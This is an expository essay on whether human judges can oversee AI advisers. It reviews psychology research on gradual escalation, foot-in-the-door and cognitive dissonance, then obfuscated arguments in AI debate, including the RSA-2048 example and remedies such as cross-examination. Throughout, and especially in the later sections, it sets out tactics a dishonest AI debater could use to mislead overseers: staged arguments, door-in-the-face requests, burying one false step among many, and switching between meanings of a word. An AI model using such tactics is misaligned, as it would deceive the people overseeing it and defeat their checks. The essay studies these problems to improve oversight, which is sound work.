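Approvers earned 4% of each estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked one round in ten at random, and an approver who had accepted an estimate more than 10% off lost $5. Approving a $14 estimate therefore paid 56 cents, while the average penalty was 50 cents if the estimate was more than 10% too high. Approvers gained very little by knowingly accepting a bad estimate, but they also had a reason to approve estimates they were unsure about.

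The gradual series left the permitted range early. By round 4 the estimate was $11.21 for a jar that held $10.01, which is 12% too high. A judge with a fixed standard would have rejected it and everything after it, but a judge who compared it with the previous estimate would have seen a difference of only 37 cents. Gino and Bazerman expected people to judge by the previous estimate. They drew on an "induction mechanism", in which people treat past behaviour as the benchmark and so accept anything close to what they last accepted.

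Over rounds 11 to 16, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the other group 24%. Three further studies varied the task and the pay:

| Study | How approvers earned money | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (76 people) | 4% of approved estimates, with the risk of a penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (74 people) | Same as Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3 (148 people), with incentives | Same as Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
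| 3, without incentives | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 (65 people) | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

Study 4 is the most relevant to oversight because its approvers had no reason to approve anything they thought was wrong. In most of the other groups, approvers made money by approving. Approvals fell sharply in Study 4, but the reported gap between the groups remained.

Study 2 was meant to measure what people believed. After 12 rounds as approvers, participants made their own estimates and earned money only if these were within 10% of the truth. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the other group $10.23. Even on the published figures, people who had watched the estimates climb to $14 moved only about a quarter of the way there. Their benchmark seems to have moved partway toward the last item rather than all the way to it.

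One result from Study 1 fits the comparison account poorly. Only 26% of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11, but 61% approved a nearly identical one in round 12. The rise in round 11 was about the same size as the earlier rises, so someone comparing each estimate with the last had no special reason to reject that one. Gino and Bazerman noticed the change and suggested that people may have become less sensitive to repeated violations, or may have been willing to reward small ones. Their tables of approvals begin at round 11, so it is hard to tell how people responded to the earlier rises.

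### The failed replication

On 25 February 2025, Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study" from the 2009 paper, that it had not confirmed the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

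In his statement, he doesn't identify the study the team repeated, or say how many people took part and what they did. So it isn't clear whether the effect disappeared or was only much smaller. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, which Bazerman and three colleagues released in 2025, is easy to confuse with this replication but concerns a later paper about how people judge unethical acts.

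Harvard's findings about Gino's data don't cover the jar experiments, because they concern four papers published between 2012 and 2020. A committee of three professors delivered its *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* in March 2023. According to The Atlantic, the committee concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in those papers. Gino denies any wrongdoing.

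The failed replication is reason enough to set the jar results aside. One of the two people who ran the study has looked again and no longer believes its result, and he knows more about the new attempt than his statement includes. We therefore can't rely on the best-known direct evidence for the effect, and the failed attempt counts somewhat against it, though overseers may still be susceptible to gradual change.

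### Auditors who heard about an earlier breach

Professional auditors resemble overseers more than students do. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) gave senior auditors from two of the four largest accounting firms a case in which a company's controller, who oversees its accounts, had set aside an aggressively low $1.5 million for warranty claims. Some auditors also read that the controller had broken a minor company rule by giving staff leftover promotional mugs and shirts, while others read that the controller had decided against giving them away.

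The auditors rated the risk of fraud on a scale from 0 to 7. Their average rating was 4.66 when the controller had broken the rule and 4.59 when the controller hadn't, a difference well within chance. They did respond to other details in the story. Their average was about 5.2 when the finance chief was harsh and aggressive, compared with 4.0 when the chief was kind.

Rose and colleagues describe this as auditors failing to react to a slippery slope, but the "slope" was a single earlier breach of an unrelated rule, not misconduct that grew little by little. The study tests whether auditors treat a small lapse as a warning of a large one, and they may have been right to think that giving away old mugs is weak evidence of fraud. It doesn't show whether they would have accepted a low warranty figure more readily if it had come down a little each year.

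### People who do the wrong thing themselves

There is more research on people who commit misconduct than on people who judge it, and its results conflict.

On one side, *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies in which people slid into increasingly unethical behaviour over several rounds. Rose and colleagues describe the comparison as one between financial incentives that grew gradually and incentives that rose suddenly. Welsh and colleagues attribute the slide to moral disengagement, in which people find justifications that let them break their own rules without feeling bad. The effect was weaker when the researchers put people in a cautious frame of mind. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) reports six experiments in which repeated dishonest acts could turn into continuous dishonesty.

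Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite in four experiments. Two of the researchers describe the game they used in Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*. Each player runs a construction company and bids against a competitor for a $120,000 contract. If the bids tie, the two companies split the contract, unless the player has bribed the official in charge. Some players could first invite the official to a banquet, which won them half of the later ties, and could then offer a trip to Paris, which won them all. Others could only offer the trip. More people offered the trip when it was the only bribe available.

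Neither the payoffs, which the researchers kept constant, nor people's moral evaluations of the two bribes could explain the difference. The researchers suggest that one bad act may be easier to excuse than a series of them. Köbis adds, in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, that people may be especially reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly when the decisions come in quick succession.

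These results aren't necessarily incompatible. In the bribery game, the gradual route had only two stages, a banquet and then a trip to Paris, and taking it meant committing two corrupt acts instead of one. In the studies by Welsh and colleagues, the temptation itself grew. It might take more than two stages, or smaller ones, for people to stop noticing the escalation.

Rose and colleagues also tested 134 controllers and business students who made the decisions themselves. Their analysis covered the 94 who were willing to break the rule about mugs and shirts. Some made that choice before deciding how to report the warranty costs, and others made it after. Under a kind finance chief, the order made no significant difference. Under a harsh one, those who had already broken the small rule chose less misreporting. To get franker answers, the researchers asked what "other controllers" would record,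 so strictly speaking these were predictions about other people.

None of this necessarily applies to overseers. Someone who offers a bribe knows they are offering it and has to manage their own conscience, whereas someone who checks an AI system's work may have a clear conscience and fail to notice how much the work has changed. Because the causes differ, a gradual approach could make people less likely to offer bribes but more likely to miss bribes offered by others.

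The two roles overlap in one respect, because approving something is also an act. The engineer who has approved 12 new alarm settings has a record of decisions to defend, which could make the thirteenth hard to refuse even for someone who remembers the original setting exactly. This is one reason to ask whether the foot-in-the-door effect is real.

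## Whether agreeing to something small leads people to agree to more

The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency of people who have agreed to a small request to agree to a larger one later. If it also holds for arguments, a judge who has accepted 19 steps will be more likely to accept the twentieth just because they accepted the others, whatever the steps are about.

People who agree to a small request to help a good cause seem to become more likely to agree to a larger one. It is much less clear whether the same effect holds for arguments, and there are some reasons to expect it to be weaker there.

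### Two experiments in Palo Alto

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported two experiments on residents of Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller from the "California Consumers' Group" phoned women picked at random from the telephone directory. He asked one group to answer a few questions about household soaps, and then asked the questions if they agreed. He made the same request of a second group but stopped once a woman had agreed, saying that he was only lining up people for the survey. He told a third group about the organisation and its survey but asked nothing of them. The much larger request came three days later, when the researchers asked all these women, and a control group they had not called before, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

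In the famous second experiment, the researchers assigned whole blocks at random to five groups and approached every third or fourth home. They made a small request of people in four of the groups, either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. They made no small request of the fifth group. Two weeks later, different researchers, who didn't know which group a household belonged to, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would have hidden most of the front of the house. The final analysis covered 105 women and seven men.

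| First contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| *Home visit, three days later* | |
| Request to answer questions, which the caller then asked | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, which the caller never asked | 33.3% |
| Description of the survey, with no request | 27.8% |
| None | 22% |
| *Large safe-driving sign, two weeks later* | |
| Request to display a small safe-driving sign | 76% |
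| Request to display a small "beautiful" sign or sign either petition | 47% |
| None | Under 20% |

Strictly speaking, the sign experiment measured the effect of asking people for something small, though textbooks usually present it as proof that agreeing to a small request leads people to agree to a large one. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the original paper, finds that the percentages include everyone who received the small request, whether or not they agreed to it. Some later accounts add that nearly everyone agreed, but the original paper reports only that agreement was about the same in the four groups.

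Counting everyone was still the right choice, because people who agree to a small request are probably more agreeable to begin with, and comparing only them with the control group would have exaggerated the effect. In the first experiment, about two thirds of the women agreed to the survey, and nobody who refused it later agreed to the home visit. So roughly 79% of the women who answered the questions accepted the visit. If the first call had made no difference to anyone, that figure should have been about 33%, because the 22% of women who would have accepted the visit anyway would all be among the two thirds who agreed to the survey.

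Two results in the table matter for staged arguments. First, women who agreed to the survey without answering it accepted the visit only slightly more often than those who merely heard about it (33.3% versus 27.8%), a difference of two or three people in an experiment with 156 women. A judge who clicks "accept" after each step has done something closer to agreeing to a survey than to answering one. Second, a request about California's beauty made people more willing to display a sign about safe driving. A commitment to safe driving can't explain this, since these people hadn't made one.

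### How large the effect is

Later experiments gave smaller and less consistent results. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues pooled the first 15 years of research and found a weak effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. In 1984, Dillard and colleagues found the effect fairly reliable for requests to help a good cause. In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) reviewed several such meta-analyses along with the individual studies, and concluded that a small request sets off several psychological processes at once, some of which make people less willing to agree. That would explain why the results vary so much, though half a dozen processes with opposing effects could explain almost any result.

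The most useful recent figures come from *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether a good or bad act makes people more likely to continue in the same way or to switch. Its first analysis covered 217 effect sizes, with 31,242 participants, from experiments that began with a good act. Only 37 came from foot-in-the-door studies, all of which involved requests to help others. In a typical such study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to give blood.

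In the first analysis, a positive number means people behaved worse after a good act than the control group did, as if they had earned some leeway, which psychologists call moral licensing. A negative number means they behaved better, so the foot-in-the-door figure of −0.44 is an *increase* in helping of 0.44 standard deviations. In the second analysis, which began with a bad act, a positive number means people made up for it and a negative number means they kept behaving badly.

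| First act | Later behaviour | Effect sizes | Average | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granting a small request to help | Granting a larger one | 37 | −0.44 | More helping |
| Other good acts | Good | 109 | 0.03 | No reliable change |
| Other good acts | Bad | 67 | 0.25 | More bad behaviour |
| Bad acts | Good | 113 | 0.27 | More good behaviour |
| Bad acts | Bad | 18 | −0.02 | No reliable change |

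If 22% of people would agree to a large request without any preparation, as in the home-visit experiment, an effect of 0.44 standard deviations means that about 39% would agree after a small request, using a standard conversion. That is a large difference for a charity, and it would be for an overseer too if the effect carried over. By the same conversion, Freedman and Fraser's own results were larger, at about 0.8 standard deviations for the home visit and at least 1.4 for the matching signs, so the most famous demonstration of the effect is a poor guide to its usual size.

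Even 0.44 could be too high. The foot-in-the-door studies had about 90 participants on average, and none of the unpublished studies that Ferguson and colleagues obtained were foot-in-the-door studies. One statistical test found no sign of missing studies. Another did, but correcting for them raised the estimate slightly, to 0.47. Ferguson and colleagues couldn't rule out an overestimate, and they knew of no large replication of these studies. Such a replication could find a much smaller effect, as happened with moral licensing. In 2001, Monin and Miller reported that people who had rejected openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision, with an effect of 0.87. A replication across many laboratories found an effect of 0.15.

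The last row of the table is relevant to the worry that one wrong approval leads to another. On average, people who had done something bad were no more likely than others to do something bad afterwards. This average is based on only 18 effect sizes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.24, so a modest tendency in either direction is possible. The studies also covered only a single bad act followed by another, not misconduct that worsens gradually, on which the evidence conflicts.

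### When a first yes makes people refuse

Agreeing to a small request sometimes makes people less likely to agree to a larger one. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied how soon the second request came (at once or two days later) and who made it (the same person or someone else). In three of the four combinations, people who had agreed to the small request were more likely than a control group to agree to the large one. In the fourth, where the same person asked again immediately, they were less likely to.

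That combination most resembles a staged argument, in which the same adviser presents another step as soon as the judge accepts the last. But the reversal may be specific to favours, so it doesn't establish that staged arguments put judges on their guard. Someone who has just done you a favour can reasonably feel that they have done their share, whereas people don't think that accepting one true statement entitles them to reject the next.

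A short delay doesn't always prevent the effect either. Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments in which both acts took place in one session, so their average of 0.44 comes entirely from short delays. Whether the same person makes both requests might explain the difference, since in some experiments a second person makes the large one. Across all the experiments that began with a good act, Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between those with one audience and those with two, but they didn't report that comparison for the foot-in-the-door studies alone.

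The effect also varies from person to person. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier work in which it was stronger among people with a strong preference for consistency. The paper's title refers to a "reverse" foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a first request makes people more likely to refuse a later one. *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (Burger and Guadagno, 2003) found the usual effect in students with a clear idea of who they were. Signing a letter to the president about aid for the homeless made these students more likely to help with a food drive a few days later. An average over many judges could therefore hide some who are easily led by their earlier answers and others who react against them.

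### Three explanations and what they imply for a judge

According to psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes partly from what they have done. Someone who signs a petition for the homeless may conclude that they are the sort of person who helps, and then act like one. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, tested this by paying some people $1 to sign such a petition. The paid signers were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic, presumably because they attributed signing to the payment. Two days later, they were also less likely to agree to work on a canned food drive.

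If this is the mechanism, agreeing to most steps in a factual argument should do little to make a judge agree to more. An engineer who reads the alarm log and agrees that the alarm went off nine times learns nothing about their own character, because anyone would have agreed. A step such as "a small loss of safety is acceptable if the night crew sleeps better" might have more effect, because an engineer who accepts it could begin to see themselves as relaxed about small risks. The theory also implies that tiny steps are a bad choice for a manipulator, because an act that takes no effort reveals very little about the person. Consistent with this, Burger found that larger first requests were more likely to produce the effect than smaller ones.

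The larger analysis gave less support to the self-perception explanation. If that explanation were right, real acts should lead to more consistency than imagined ones, and a good act should mainly affect later behaviour in the same area of life. Ferguson and colleagues found neither pattern after controlling for other differences between the experiments. They acknowledge that whether an act was real or imagined is a crude measure of effort, since some real acts take hardly any.

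A second explanation is that people want to be consistent. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) write that a preparatory act, such as signing a petition or putting a sticker on a car, can make people feel committed to the attitude that goes with it. They then agree to the next request to avoid contradicting that attitude. If this is right, judges should be most vulnerable when their answers are on record and the adviser can quote those answers back to them.

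In an argument, though, wanting to be consistent is often a good thing, because the steps of a valid argument imply its conclusion, whereas signing a petition doesn't imply that one should put up a billboard. A judge who accepts all the steps and denies the conclusion is right to be bothered, and can respond by doubting a step instead of accepting the conclusion. But taking back a step can be embarrassing, especially if the judge accepted it without hesitation an hour earlier. So if commitment does any harm in a staged argument, it probably does so by making judges reluctant to reopen earlier steps when new evidence counts against them.

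The third explanation is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. Holding two conflicting thoughts is unpleasant, and people try to get rid of the discomfort. Someone who has freely done something they disapprove of can't easily undo it, so they may come to disapprove of it less. In oversight, an engineer who reluctantly approves a setting of 70°C, and feels they could have refused, might talk themselves into thinking 70°C is fine, which would make the next approval easier.

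Dissonance arises only when a person feels some reluctance, and a good staged argument avoids causing any. An engineer who sees nothing wrong with going from 60°C to 61°C has no discomfort to relieve. Dissonance could therefore matter only late in the series, once the proposals had begun to look doubtful.

### Whether free choice changes people's minds

Researchers usually test dissonance by getting people to argue against their own opinion, a method called induced compliance. In 1983, Croyle and Cooper had students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus write in favour of it. They reminded some of these students that they were free to decline and simply told others to write. A third group wrote against the ban, in line with their own views. According to the theory, the reminder should matter a great deal, because people who were only following instructions have an excuse for what they wrote.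 The students who were reminded did change their attitudes more. The effect was very large, at 2.4 standard deviations, but each group had only ten students.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view with a reminder that they were free to decline, some wrote one without the reminder, and others wrote about something neutral. The reminder made no significant difference to their attitudes afterwards. However, people who wrote against their own view ended up less opposed to the other side than people who wrote a neutral essay.

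*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) responded to other psychologists who questioned what this failure meant. In the most serious objection, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that people who hadn't received the reminder still rated their freedom at the middle of the scale on average. If both groups felt fairly free, both should have felt some dissonance, and comparing them would show little. Pauer and colleagues added that researchers now tell all participants in consent forms that taking part is voluntary. They also found that among people who argued against their own view, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

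Sleegers and colleagues replied that researchers had still claimed support for the theory from nine earlier studies in which the group without the reminder reported even higher feelings of freedom. The link between feeling free and changing one's mind might have nothing to do with dissonance, because people with strong opinions might both resist change and feel pushed around when they have to argue the other side. The link also ran the opposite way among people who wrote the neutral essay, which the theory doesn't obviously explain.

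The objection about felt freedom is reasonable, and the replicators accept that it justifies some caution about their result. They also say they tested one method and did not disprove the whole theory. But the earlier evidence for this method is weak. Sleegers and colleagues list about 100 previous experiments. None averaged more than 70 people per group, most had fewer than 25, and none had a plan registered in advance. Small studies without one are the most likely to produce impressive effects that later disappear.

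The part of the result that held up may be more relevant to oversight. Writing the case for a view seems to move people towards it, whether or not anyone has reminded them that they can refuse. This may be because of dissonance, or because people who have to think up good arguments find some of them convincing. Either way, it is a reason to be cautious about making the judge write a justification for every step they accept. Doing so might catch some bad steps, but a judge who accepted 20 steps would also have argued the adviser's case 20 times. Asking the judge for the best reason to doubt each step would avoid this.

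### From favours to arguments

Granting a favour is different from believing a claim. People can agree to display a sign without any view on whether it will prevent accidents, but a judge can't sincerely accept that a second sensor covers the cooling pipe without believing it. The judge can also be mistaken about the sensor, whereas a neighbour who grants a favour hasn't accepted a claim that could be false. There is also no general rule that people continue as they began, since the foot-in-the-door effect was reliable only for requests to help, and other good acts had almost no effect on later good behaviour.

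*Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* comes somewhat closer to testing argument, because it combined a small request with a persuasive message. It made no difference whether the small and large requests concerned the same issue, much as in Freedman and Fraser's sign experiment. The researchers had expected the small request to work only when the issues matched. However, when they did match, the message and the small request had a cumulative effect. An adviser might therefore achieve more by both giving reasons and getting the judge to act on them than by doing either alone. But the researchers measured whether people granted a large request, and people may do that without becoming any surer of a claim.

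A direct test would get people to agree to premises and then measure their belief in a conclusion. A rise in belief wouldn't be enough to show a foot-in-the-door effect, because premises are supposed to raise belief in a conclusion. The experiment would also need a group that reads the same premises without having to accept them, like the women who heard about the soap survey but received no request. If people who had to click "accept" on each premise were more likely than this group to believe the conclusion, including when it was false, then accepting the premises would have an effect of its own. Studies that record judges' beliefs turn by turn come close to this test, but if every judge has to answer at every turn, they can't separate the effect of answering from the effect of the premises.

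Debate also differs from the psychology experiments in having an opponent. Nobody told Freedman and Fraser's residents that the sign would look dreadful. In a debate, the honest debater can tell the judge that step 7 was wrong and explain why, which gives the judge a respectable reason to withdraw their agreement. This could weaken the judge's commitment considerably, or it could strengthen it if the judge has already ruled on step 7 and takes the criticism as an attack on their own judgement. In consultancy, where there is no opponent, the judge would have to go back to step 7 unprompted.

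An adviser could also use the door-in-the-face technique, which starts with a request so large that people refuse it and follows with a smaller one. Meta-analyses that Ferguson and colleagues cite found that people who had refused the large request were more likely to grant the smaller one than people who had received only the smaller one. The adviser at the chemical plant could propose removing the alarm altogether, wait for the engineer to refuse, and then ask only to silence it at night. The engineer would have heard and rejected the extreme conclusion, but could still approve something they shouldn't. So putting the largest proposal first doesn't by itself protect a judge from the effects of order.

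The harm that commitment is most likely to do would be fairly easy to test for. An experimenter could give two groups the adviser's 20 steps about the cooling line and ask only one group to formally accept each step. Both groups would then see a maintenance record proving that the second sensor has been disconnected since spring. If the group that accepted each step is slower to give up the claim about the sensor, or gives it up but still wants to switch off the alarm, then asking for agreement at each step does harm. An oversight method could reduce that harm by treating every acceptance as provisional, but this works only if somebody can identify the false step, and in some long arguments neither the judge nor either debater can.

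## Long arguments in which nobody can find the false step

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few false steps that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in December 2020, after running debates with people as debaters and judges. Some researchers had already pointed out that playing a debate well can take more computing power than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano found that people can produce such arguments in plain English, about short physics puzzles, without making them look suspicious. This finding started the worry about real debates. Newer debate rules, such as prover-estimator debate, deal with part of the problem.

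An early case was a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was playing both sides, and knew that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure must be higher in one pipe and that this pipe's water must squirt further. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But recursive debate settles a dispute by narrowing it down to one small claim, and the honest side didn't know which claim to choose.

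### What the judge sees

Suppose the AI adviser's case for switching off the cooling alarm runs to 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A second AI argues for keeping the alarm. Both AIs have learned from the records of many plants that lines like this one need an alarm, so both recognize that the conclusion is wrong. But neither has found the false step, and checking all 1,000 would take too long. The second AI can tell the engineer only that each step has a small chance of being false.

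Suppose instead that the alarm really is redundant and all 1,000 steps are true. The second AI is now the dishonest one, but it can make exactly the same speech.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument under attack |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| What the opponent tells the judge | There is a false step, but I can't find it | There is a false step, but I can't find it |
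| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is almost always true | It is always true |

The two arguments differ only slightly, and only in the last row. If the engineer checks 20 steps at random, all of them will be true in the honest argument, and there is a 98% chance that all of them will be true in the obfuscated one. An engineer who was 50% sure that the argument was honest should therefore be 50.5% sure after finding 20 true steps.

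Changing the rule for unresolved disputes doesn't help. If judges accept any argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw, as they did under the 2019 rules, dishonest debaters can win by making their arguments too long to search. Rejecting such arguments instead lets dishonest debaters defeat any long honest argument by insisting that it has a flaw somewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reject arguments that small errors could overturn, because they consider it safer to wrongly reject an argument than to wrongly accept one.

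If the honest debater could convince the judge that any flaw in their argument would be easy to find, the opponent's failure to find one would be good evidence that it has none. Barnes and Christiano therefore add that the problem arises only if the honest debater also can't show this. A flaw may in fact be hard to find, or the debater may know it would be easy to find only from long experience that the judge doesn't share.

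The other ways of misleading the engineer depended on the engineer losing track of small doubts, comparing each step with the last one, or sticking to earlier answers. An engineer who did none of these things would still end up at 50.5% here. Debate fails in this case because it relies on the opponent to lead the judge to the false step, and the opponent cannot find it. Showing a running product of the probabilities would stop the engineer from trusting the obfuscated argument, but it would also make them distrust an equally long argument that was entirely sound.

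### The RSA-2048 example

A clear example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find the two factors in a reasonable time on today's computers.

The honest debater says that the number has factors, and supports this with a standard test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none. They pick some number X and claim that there is no factor below X and no factor above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be able to factor RSA-2048. (Strictly, both claims should cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. One of the two primes is below the square root and the other is above it, so otherwise the honest debater would know which claim to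 attack first, though not which to attack a few rounds later.)

Halving, which made debate look so powerful, fails when the opponent can't tell which half of an argument contains the false step. In an argument of 1,024 steps, an opponent who guesses each time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step. For RSA-2048, narrowing down to a single number takes about a thousand rounds, and the chance of guessing right every time is less than 1 in $10^{300}$. The prime-counting example in *AI safety via debate* also needs an opponent who can tell which half of a false count is wrong. That assumption is legitimate there because the paper's theory gives debaters unlimited computing power.

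Barnes and Christiano don't think that RSA-2048 would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater's proof is short enough to check in full. The honest debater could also explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake is much stronger evidence than the honest debater's failure to find a factor. But the difference is not always this large, and Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some false proofs for years. A computer can check every step of a proof written for a proof checker, so the problem is most serious for arguments whose steps need human judgement.

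The example also depends on factoring being hard. On 1 December 2026, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed RSA-2048 as unbroken, and the largest number in the public record of factored RSA numbers had 896 bits. There were rumours in late November that an AI lab had found a much easier way to factor, but according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented. If the rumours are true, the example will need a different hard problem, but obfuscated arguments about subjects such as icebergs will be no easier to refute.

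One possible remedy is to test whether the dishonest debater could know what it claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the honest debater multiplies two new primes and asks a fresh copy of the opponent about the factors of the product. The honest debater knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy can't answer, the opponent presumably couldn't have known that RSA-2048 has no factors in some range either.

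A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply conceded that the honest debater would then have to show that the new question is about as hard as the original, and that nobody knows how to express this precisely enough for a proof. The method also requires practice questions with known answers, which some hard problems don't allow. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles data so that nobody can practically reverse it. If the question is whether some input produces a particular output, making up a version with a known answer is as hard as solving the problem.

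### How a single falsehood hides among many steps

Suppose that F is false, and take any other statement A. Exactly one of these two claims is false:

- A
- If A, then F

A valid argument for a false statement F can consist of two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, since in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Someone who has no idea whether A is true knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which.

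Barnes and Christiano show that each claim can split again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. This is the lottery paradox again. A debater who knows that F is false becomes slightly more suspicious of the remaining claims each time one turns out to be true.

Barnes and Christiano changed their rules to let the honest debater express this. The honest debater can now say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that the second claim has no chance *if A is true*, instead of giving each claim a 50% chance. This states the honest debater's beliefs more accurately, but it doesn't help anyone find the false claim.

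A dishonest debater can also spread an error in a quantity across many small parts. Suppose the debater overstates a large count by eight and splits the range into 1,024 intervals. Only eight of the claimed interval counts need to be wrong, by one each. An honest debater who can count a small interval exactly, but can only estimate large ones, doesn't know which eight are wrong and has less than a 1% chance of picking one of them at random.

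### The physics arguments

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree in which the answers to smaller questions are meant to imply the answer above them. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it.

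Barnes and Christiano then laid out parts of two honest arguments for comparison, and these were also long and fragile. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The two debaters' probabilities for its final claims differed by at most four percentage points (about 100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which they call "probably unreasonable". The other argument had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

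The 99% figure follows from the way the rules scored probabilities. If the winner were whoever gave the true answer the higher probability, a debater who claimed 99.99% would beat one who correctly said 98% in 98% of cases. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes a debater who gives a very low probability to something true. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater's expected score is higher only if the claim is at least 98.9% likely. A layperson probably could not tell reliably whether a claim about buoyancy is 99% or 96% likely.

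Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, often don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, so a mismatch between the two doesn't reliably identify an obfuscated argument. An expert may reach the right answer by using shortcuts that a layperson doesn't understand, and then have to build a much longer argument for the judge.

The experimental evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. They had written some such arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that someone could become good at it with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these experiments, and take this as a sign that AI debaters may well drift towards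 it in some settings. The argument about the two pipes fits that description, but the published trees are weaker evidence for it because the researchers were deliberately looking for ways to defeat their own rules. They found a plausible strategy but did not measure how often it beats a capable opponent.

Barnes also mentioned that some arguments about mechanics look a bit fishy to someone who knows the subject, for example because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. Barnes would have had no such sense of what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. Most judges of advanced AI systems will presumably be in that position.

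### Tricks that have a remedy

The team had more success with other dishonest tactics. One was to switch between two meanings of a word. In one example, the dishonest debater argues that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater adds the three primes up to 5 to two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two primes in that range, but 5 is counted twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the range contains only one prime, 7. A debater who can choose the meaning after hearing an objection can answer either one.

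The same thing happened with "the iceberg" in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub overflows only if the total displacement of the ice and air rises, which it doesn't. Explaining this to a judge in 250 characters often didn't work.

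The remedy is cross-examination. A copy of each debater is saved whenever it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the claim meant. The copy can't see which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If repeated questioning produces different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. With human debaters, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original claim can answer instead. A debater could still try to avoid giving any clear answer, but Barnes and colleagues hope that quoting the evasions to the judge will be enough.

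Dishonest debaters also made claims that were each true but together gave a false impression, as in the argument that melting ice must lower the water level. Under the earlier rules, the honest debater had to dispute one claim, but all of them were true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can make this question the topic of the next round and point out what the claims left out.

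A further rule discourages pointless digressions by making debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will recover those points on reaching it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument will keep losing points without finding a mistake.

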